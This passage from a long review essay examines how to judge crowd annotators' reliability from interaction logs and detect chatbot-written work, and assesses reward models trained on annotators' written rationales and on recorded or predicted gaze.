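The difference is about one forecast in a hundred, and over 96% of the suspect group's forecasts were not exact copies, so Matsui and colleagues go too far in calling the whole group low-quality. A match between a particular forecast and a chart the worker had just opened is better evidence of copying. If an annotation project's interface suggests a choice, the project could run a similar check by looking for annotators who accept the suggestion without opening the responses.

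### Preference labels without known answers

These models are hard to apply to preference labels mainly because many pairs have no known correct answer. Researchers could train a model on pairs that do, such as two pieces of code of which only one runs, and apply it to the rest. But careful annotators may behave differently depending on what they are comparing. Testing code takes time, while someone choosing between two poems may know at once which they prefer.

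Training the model to predict agreement is easier, but low agreement can reflect a minority taste rather than carelessness. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists. Suppose everyone reads carefully, and the responses in each pair differ only in whether they use paragraphs or a list. An annotator who prefers paragraphs will agree with a randomly chosen colleague about 18% of the time, and so will be rated less reliable than one who tosses a coin and agrees 50% of the time.

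The model could also underrate annotators who don't share the minority taste. If annotators who like paragraphs also scroll more slowly, the model will learn to associate slow scrolling with unreliability and give lower scores to anyone else who scrolls slowly.

Requiring a minimum amount of reading isn't a safe substitute, because coverage in PreferRead was almost the same whether or not annotators agreed. De Langis and colleagues still suggest using reading data to model reliability. Such a model could be trained to predict whether annotators repeat their own choices. This wouldn't penalise unusual tastes, but consistency has the weaknesses described earlier.

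Recent projects with subjective labels have used simpler checks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) ranked items by how much an earlier group had agreed on them, and used the ranking to build a test of whether annotators understood the task. Each annotator got two test questions. This is a reasonable use of agreement if almost nobody would disagree on the questions after reading the instructions. But if each question has two possible answers, someone who guesses will answer both correctly a quarter of the time.

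In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) had students identify the emotion behind remarks such as "That's certainly one approach." They flagged answers that took less than 3 seconds or more than 600, annotators who gave the same answer over 80% of the time, and contradictions such as choosing "joy" but rating the feeling as very unpleasant. The checks flagged 2.6% of the 900 annotations, and the researchers excluded nobody. Agreement was low (kappa = 0.21), but because the remarks were ambiguous, they did not treat this as a sign of poor work.

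Checking for contradictions is especially useful for preference labels because it doesn't require known answers or agreement between annotators. A project could flag an annotator who prefers A overall after rating B higher on every quality, and ask them to reconsider.

Disagreement among language models may help identify ambiguous items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers coded short texts, and their answers were more divided on texts where language models also disagreed. A rater model could use a lower expected agreement rate for such items, so that disagreement on them isn't counted as annotator unreliability. This adjustment wouldn't protect annotators with minority tastes from being rated unreliable on items where the language models all agree with the majority.

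### Labels and reasons from a chatbot

An annotator can also ask a chatbot to do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had 44 MTurk workers summarise medical abstracts. A classifier they trained to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's classified 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries as AI-generated, depending on how strict they made it.

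Veselovsky and colleagues logged keystrokes and pasting to check the classifier. The classifier labeled as human all five summaries that workers typed without pasting. Pasting was weak evidence of AI use, since the classifier's strict version also labeled as human 26 of the 41 summaries with pasted text. Some workers had pasted phrases from the abstract. In a follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), the classifier attributed 55% of summaries to AI when workers had copied text and 9% when they hadn't.

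In a more recent study, *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if someone copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, pasted text for every open question, or admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk for the same five-minute survey, but Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI.

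Other signals were less useful. The suspected AI users were not faster than the rest, so a speed check would have missed them. Flagging people who often switched browser tabs agreed with the main test in 79.9% of cases, but assuming that nobody had used AI would have agreed in 77%. The reported figures imply that tab switching flagged 42 people, 18 of whom the main test had not flagged, and missed 22 of the 46 suspected AI users.

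Some projects disable copying and pasting, as the 2026 study of crowd workers did. When Xu and Malkin tried this with 51 people on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used AI. They also found that 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Keystroke data was missing for 13.7%, perhaps because those workers had disabled the logging script.

These methods are better at detecting AI-written rationales than AI-made labels. An annotator can take a screenshot of both responses, ask a chatbot which is better, and click on the chatbot's choice without copying or pasting anything. A rationale written by a chatbot also doesn't prove that the chatbot chose the label. In the drone survey, suspected AI users did worse than other respondents (67.4% correct, compared with 90.9%) on a multiple-choice comprehension question that chatbots answer easily. Xu and Malkin think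 some of them used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through the other questions.

A detailed rationale is therefore poor evidence of effort. The suspected AI answers in the drone survey were longer, more detailed and more polished than the others, so a project that rewards these qualities could favour annotators who use chatbots. Chun and colleagues treated thoughtful explanations as a sign that annotators were engaged, which may have worked for a class of students.

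### Monitoring, mistakes and pay

Annotators who know the thresholds can adapt to them. If a project flags choices made in under three seconds, they can wait for four. If it measures coverage, they can scroll to the end of each response without reading. Rzeszotarski and Kittur merged repeated scrolling into a single event so that aimless scrolling would not look like work, but this stops only the crudest attempts. Keeping the thresholds secret would help, but it would also make it harder for annotators to contest a decision.

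Logs can also misrepresent people who use assistive technology. Someone using a screen reader may not move the pointer, and dictated text may appear all at once, as if pasted. Neither Rzeszotarski and Kittur nor Goyal and colleagues report separate results for such users, and overall accuracy can hide the problem. If two annotators in a hundred use a screen reader and a model wrongly flags both, its accuracy falls by only two percentage points. Projects should let annotators say that their logs will look unusual, without making them disclose a disability. They should also treat missing data as missing rather than as inactivity. In the noun experiment, 15 of 200 submissions had no usable log because of the workers' browsers.

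Recording what people type and where they click is intrusive, and a script can do it without their knowledge. Rzeszotarski and Kittur had workers press a button to send their logs, and Xu and Malkin described the recording in their consent form. Goyal and colleagues published their workers' logs, partly because earlier teams had released neither data nor code, which made their work hard to repeat. But Matsui and colleagues warn against sharing logs with other platforms without permission.

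Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI. Matsui and colleagues pay flagged workers the same as others but suggest inviting them less often, which still reduces their income. When error rates are as high as those for tab switching, neither withholding pay nor reducing invitations is fair without further evidence.

The best argument for monitoring is that it can reduce the need for test questions and repeated labels. Test questions take up paid time, and annotators can learn to recognise them or share the answers. Training a model on logs still requires some known answers, but Rzeszotarski and Kittur found that 37 scored submissions were enough to predict accuracy on the other noun lists better than chance. Once trained, the model can assess a newcomer's first label.

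For preference labels, the safest use of a model that predicts reliability from interaction logs is to choose which pairs to show an annotator again. The project should also repeat a random sample of the pairs the model didn't flag. If annotators change their labels just as often on those pairs, the flags aren't identifying unreliable labels.

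## Models of preference trained on annotators' reasons and gaze

A rater model can also predict which response someone will pick, instead of how far to trust the label they gave. In its most general form, it estimates

P(label | prompt, responses, annotator, process data)

An ordinary reward model uses only the prompt and the responses, so it predicts the same choice for everyone. Including the annotator as an input lets the prediction vary from person to person. Process data is anything recorded about how the annotator chose, such as a written rationale, their gaze, or the response times discussed earlier.

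### Process data in training and in prediction

A reward model in use has to score new responses that no annotator has read, so it can't rely on an annotator's gaze or reasons as input. In the study of AI-generated images, Papadopoulos and colleagues predicted people's choices from their gaze with 68% accuracy, even after leaving out the last place they looked. They tested the model on participants it had not been trained on. But the model needs gaze data from the person making the choice, so a developer can't use it to predict which of two new images people will like.

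A model that uses gaze could improve the data used to train reward models. The number of times people looked from one image to the other distinguished confident choices from less confident ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common answer. A developer could give the confident choices more weight when training an ordinary reward model, which would not need gaze data once trained.

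Written rationales are even less suitable as inputs at prediction time because a rationale such as "B was more accurate" reveals which response the annotator preferred.

One solution is to use process data only in training. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) does this for questions about images. Its model learns from examples of reasoning that follow where people looked, but after training it needs only the image and the question. Another solution is to predict the process data from the text, as most gaze-based reward models do.

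### Reasons that people wrote

Developers can use written rationales in at least three ways. They can train a preference model to write a comparison of the two responses before choosing one. They can train it to predict the rationale as well as the preference label, without requiring it to write a rationale later. Or they can extract criteria, such as accuracy and length, from many rationales and have the model score responses on each.

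Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tried the first approach with reasons from people. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses, said how much better the winner was, and explained why. After filtering, the dataset had 7,118 pairs. Wang and colleagues trained several versions of the same 70-billion-parameter language model on it and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of the test used in the MultiPref experiment:

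| Version | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 84.0 |
| Writes a justification, then a verdict | 88.1 |
| Gives only the verdict | 90.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with stronger preferences weighted more heavily | 92.7 |

Learning to write justifications lowered the score by 1.9 points compared with learning only the verdicts. The loss came mostly from mathematics and coding, where accuracy fell from 90.9% to 84.9%. On pairs that compared a good response with a great one, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 82.2%. Perhaps the model learned to write that a solution was correct without working through it, as an annotator might in a short explanation. The lower score doesn't show that annotators gave false reasons, since a true reason can still be a poor example for a model to imitate.

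Before giving their reasons, annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so they had just seen a list of things to mention. They could reject both responses but couldn't call a tie, which meant that someone with no preference between two acceptable responses had to choose one and justify it.

A later dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), shows why it is hard to extract criteria from such reasons. Its developers searched annotators' justifications for keywords and linked 49.4% of them to correctness, 49.5% to coherence and 31.2% to verbosity. These percentages do not measure how much weight annotators gave each quality. A keyword search would count "both are accurate, but B is shorter" towards correctness, although the annotator is saying that correctness made no difference. The percentages also depend on how much people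 write. Justifications averaged 215 characters, compared with 483 in the earlier dataset, and mentioned every quality less often.

### Reasons that a language model wrote

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, made the rationale an added target. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. To the usual loss they added a term for the rationale:

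loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) − γ log P(rationale | prompt, chosen beats rejected)

The number γ sets how much the rationale counts in the loss, which matters because a rationale contains far more words than a label. A model that gives each response a 50% chance of having won has a loss of 0.69 on the label. If the rationale has 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gives each a probability of 0.3, the total loss on the rationale is about 48. With γ at 1, training would mostly teach the model to write rationales.

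Just and colleagues report that when they added rationales, they needed as little as a third of the data that DPO needed with labels alone. With the same amount of data, adding rationales raised the chatbot's win rate against its starting model by 8–9%. The rationales also seemed to change what the chatbot learned. When they mentioned conciseness, its responses became much shorter.

Just and colleagues took existing preference datasets and asked a language model to explain why the winning response was better. De Langis and colleagues describe these explanations as annotators' rationales, but the model had not made the choice and was told only which response had won. Its explanations were therefore post-hoc rationalisations, though they still improved training.

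The result from Just and colleagues is therefore useful for training chatbots, but it isn't evidence about how annotators choose. For the same reason, an improvement from human rationales wouldn't show that the rationales were true.

### Reward models with predicted gaze

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, built GazeReward, a reward model that takes in reading times along with the text. Two existing models predicted how long a reader would look at each word, based on recordings of people reading other texts, and nobody read the responses for this study.

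A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. GazeReward uses a small network to turn the predicted reading times into lists of the same length. It either puts these lists in front of the text or adds them to the lists for the corresponding tokens. Training then proceeds as for any reward model. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, gave the preferred response the higher score:

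| Dataset | Test pairs | Text only | Average of six gaze versions | Best gaze version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 416 | 65.5 | 69.8 | 71.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 364 | 53.3 | 59.6 | 62.4 |

The paper reports relative gains, so it lists the improvement from 53.3% to 62.4% as 17%. The average gain across the six versions is a fairer measure than the largest gain, because the best of six results is more likely to be high by chance. The average is still 4.3 percentage points on one dataset and 6.3 on the other, and all six versions beat the text-only model on both.

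However, the text-only models were weak. On HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B did little better than chance. On RewardBench, adding gaze raised Mistral 7B's score from 41.2% to as much as 60.5%, but almost half of that gain only brought the model up to the 50% expected by chance.

More fundamentally, predicted gaze can't contain information about the annotators. The prediction depends only on the text, which the reward model already has:

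P(label | text, gaze predicted from text) = P(label | text)

Predicted reading times would therefore add nothing to a perfect text-only model, but they may help an imperfect one by marking unusual or important words that a small model would otherwise take longer to learn about. The extra network and input could also help by themselves. All of these gains could occur even if annotators did not read as predicted.

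*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) refines GazeReward by spreading each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours. Readers of English take in about 3–4 letters to the left of the point they are looking at and 14–15 to the right. The paper uses a bell curve with a separate width for each side, which the model adjusts during training. In one version the widths averaged 0.80 tokens on the left and 3.47 on the right, so the next token on the left gets 46% as much weight as the central one, and the next on the right gets 96%.

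Accuracy on OASST1, averaged over six training runs, rose from 69.2% to 74.8%. The baseline was a version of GazeReward that did not spread the reading times, not a text-only model. A curve with equal widths on both sides reached 74.2%, so the resemblance to human vision explains little of the gain. On HelpSteer2, accuracy rose less, from 59.5% to 62.6%, and the model learned a curve that was wider on the left.

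The largest gain was on UltraFeedback, from 65.7% to 74.2%. Its preferences come from a language model's ratings, so the improvement can't be due to a better account of how human annotators read. It suggests that the method helps the reward model process text, whether a person or a language model chose the responses.

Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, used predicted gaze to train chatbots. In one method, GazeReward scored the responses. In the other, an ordinary reward model gave the whole response a reward R, which they divided among its tokens by predicted reading time:

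reward for token i = R × e^(tᵢ) / (e^(t₁) + … + e^(tₙ))

Both methods needed fewer training steps before the chatbot stopped improving. On HH-RLHF, the number fell from 41 to 28 with GazeReward and to 22 with the divided reward. On another dataset it fell from 53 to about 30 with either method. The finished chatbots were about equally good with and without gaze.

The gaze model assigned average scores of 0.27 to verbs, 0.23 to nouns and 0.01 to the word "to". If the formula uses scores on this scale, a verb gets only about 29% more reward than "to", which is close to an even split. Galliamov and colleagues also cite earlier work that sped up training by dividing the reward according to the reward model's attention rather than gaze. A fair test would therefore compare predicted gaze with an equal split across tokens and with a simple rule that favours nouns and verbs.

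### Recorded gaze

OASST-ETC, the dataset mentioned earlier, has the eye-tracking recordings that GazeReward lacks. It covers responses to 360 prompts, with three readers per prompt. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not train a reward model, so there is no gain in accuracy to report, but they compared the recordings with one of the gaze predictors used in GazeReward.

The readers spent longer per word on rejected responses. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the reported effect sizes imply that choosing the response with the shorter time per word would identify the preferred one in about 58% of pairs with recorded gaze and 55% with predicted gaze. For pairs on which the readers agreed, the figures would be 60% and 54%, and the result for predicted gaze could easily be chance.

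Predicted gaze therefore loses much of an already weak signal, which is unsurprising because the predictor was trained on 800 sentences averaging about 16 tokens. This loss makes it less likely that GazeReward's improvement of several points came from reproducing how people read preferred and rejected responses.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also compared the readers' attention with that of language models. Llama 3.1's attention generally matched the readers' more closely before developers trained it on preferences to make it a reward model than afterward. A model can evidently become better at predicting preferences without attending to the same words as people.

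*AlEYEgnment* (2025) trained language models with recorded and predicted gaze, and they became better at classifying sentences as grammatical or not. That is a much narrower judgment than choosing between two chatbot responses.

### Disagreement that a single score hides

None of these reward models distinguishes between annotators, so each learns one set of preferences for everyone. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues removed the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most and the 22% on which their preferences averaged out to about zero. These removals, together with dropping outlying votes, raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. They also removed many of the pairs for which annotators' reasons would have been most informative.

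Zhang and colleagues studied such disagreements in MultiPref, where they affected 39% of pairs, and in an unfiltered version of HelpSteer2, where they affected 24%. They assigned causes to a sample from each dataset, and a pair could have several:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
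| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Whether a response is safe | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Ordinary reward models don't represent these divisions well. Zhang and colleagues trained one such model on combined labels. On HelpSteer2, its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when most called a tie. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to favor one side's choice almost as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

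Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, chosen at random, these models were 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to identify which was which.

A range of scores can show that annotators will disagree, but not which response each will prefer. Their reasons might help predict that. Suppose two annotators both pick response A, one because it is shorter and the other because it is more accurate. If the next pair has a short response with a mistake and a long, correct one, their reasons suggest they will make opposite choices. This assumes that the reasons people give reflect their general priorities, and the experiments with homes and films give that assumption some support.

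### Groups that mark different reasons

People who agree on a label may still disagree about the reasons for it. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked some annotators to judge whether sentences were positive or negative and others to answer common-sense questions. The annotators then highlighted the words that supported their choices. The analysis covered 744 people, divided equally among six groups by age (younger or older) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white).

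The groups differed systematically in the words they marked, even on items where all six had chosen the same label. Jakobsen and colleagues also calculated which words most influenced each of 16 language models. These words tended to match those marked by older and white annotators best, and larger models did not match the annotators' words better than smaller ones.

Each item had only one annotator from each group, so a difference between groups on a given item could just be an ordinary difference between two people. Each task also involved a single text and usually had an obvious answer, unlike a choice between two chatbot responses. Still, the result is a reason for caution when training a preference model on reasons from a narrow group of annotators.

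### What a gain in accuracy proves

An annotator's false explanation of a choice can improve a preference model if it describes a real difference between the responses. Suppose annotators pick the longer response 80% of the time, just because it is longer. In 90% of pairs, the longer response also has more practical detail. When asked why they chose it, they all say "more practical detail", although that never influenced their choice.

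A model that learned only to favour practical detail would be right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of cases. The stated reason doesn't explain how these people chose, but it predicts their choices fairly well because the more detailed response is usually also the longer one. On the 10% of pairs where it isn't, the model would be right only 20% of the time. Researchers who suspect a rationalisation should therefore check accuracy on pairs where the stated reason and the suspected one would lead to different choices.

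It also helps to retrain the model with something else in place of the annotators' reasons:

| Control | What the model gets | What it means if accuracy stays as high |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled reasons | A reason from another pair in which the same side won | The reasons didn't need to fit the responses |
| Someone else's reasons | An explanation by a person who sees the pair and the choice | The annotator's own account added nothing |
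| Text of the same length | A neutral summary of both responses | More text helped, whether or not it gave reasons |

The shuffled reasons have to come from pairs with the same winning side. Otherwise about half of them would contradict the label, and that alone would make the model do worse. They should also match the original reasons in length, because a long rationale can dominate the training loss, as in the calculation for DPO.

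Comparing the annotator's reasons with an observer's applies the observer test described earlier to a preference model. Suppose accuracy is 70% with labels alone, 71% with shuffled reasons, and 75% with either the annotator's own reasons or an observer's. The reasons then help only by describing differences that an observer could also notice. If the annotator's own reasons instead raised accuracy to 77% while the observer's stayed at 75%, the annotator's reasons would probably contain something that the observer couldn't infer.

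As with the worker logs, a model may learn to recognise annotators who appear in both the training and test data, in this case by their writing. Testing it on people whose labels were all kept out of training, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did, shows whether it works for new annotators.

But an annotator's reasons may be useful because they are personal. To test this, researchers could train a model on some of an annotator's choices and reasons and have it predict that annotator's later choices. They could then repeat the test, replacing the reasons with those of another annotator who made the same choices. PreferRead's ten pairs per annotator are too few for this test.

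Models trained on gaze need similar controls. Researchers could shuffle the reading times among the words of a response, or replace them with the length of each word. In OASST-ETC, longer words took longer to read (a correlation of 0.43), so word length might provide part of the same benefit without eye tracking. If the gaze was recorded, researchers could also substitute another person's gaze over the same two responses. If the model does just as well with the substitute, it has learned how people generally read those responses rather than how this annotator chose.

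These comparisons need large test sets because the differences between controls may be small. If two models disagree on 10% of pairs, a test needs about 2,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy. GazeReward's test sets had about 400 pairs each.
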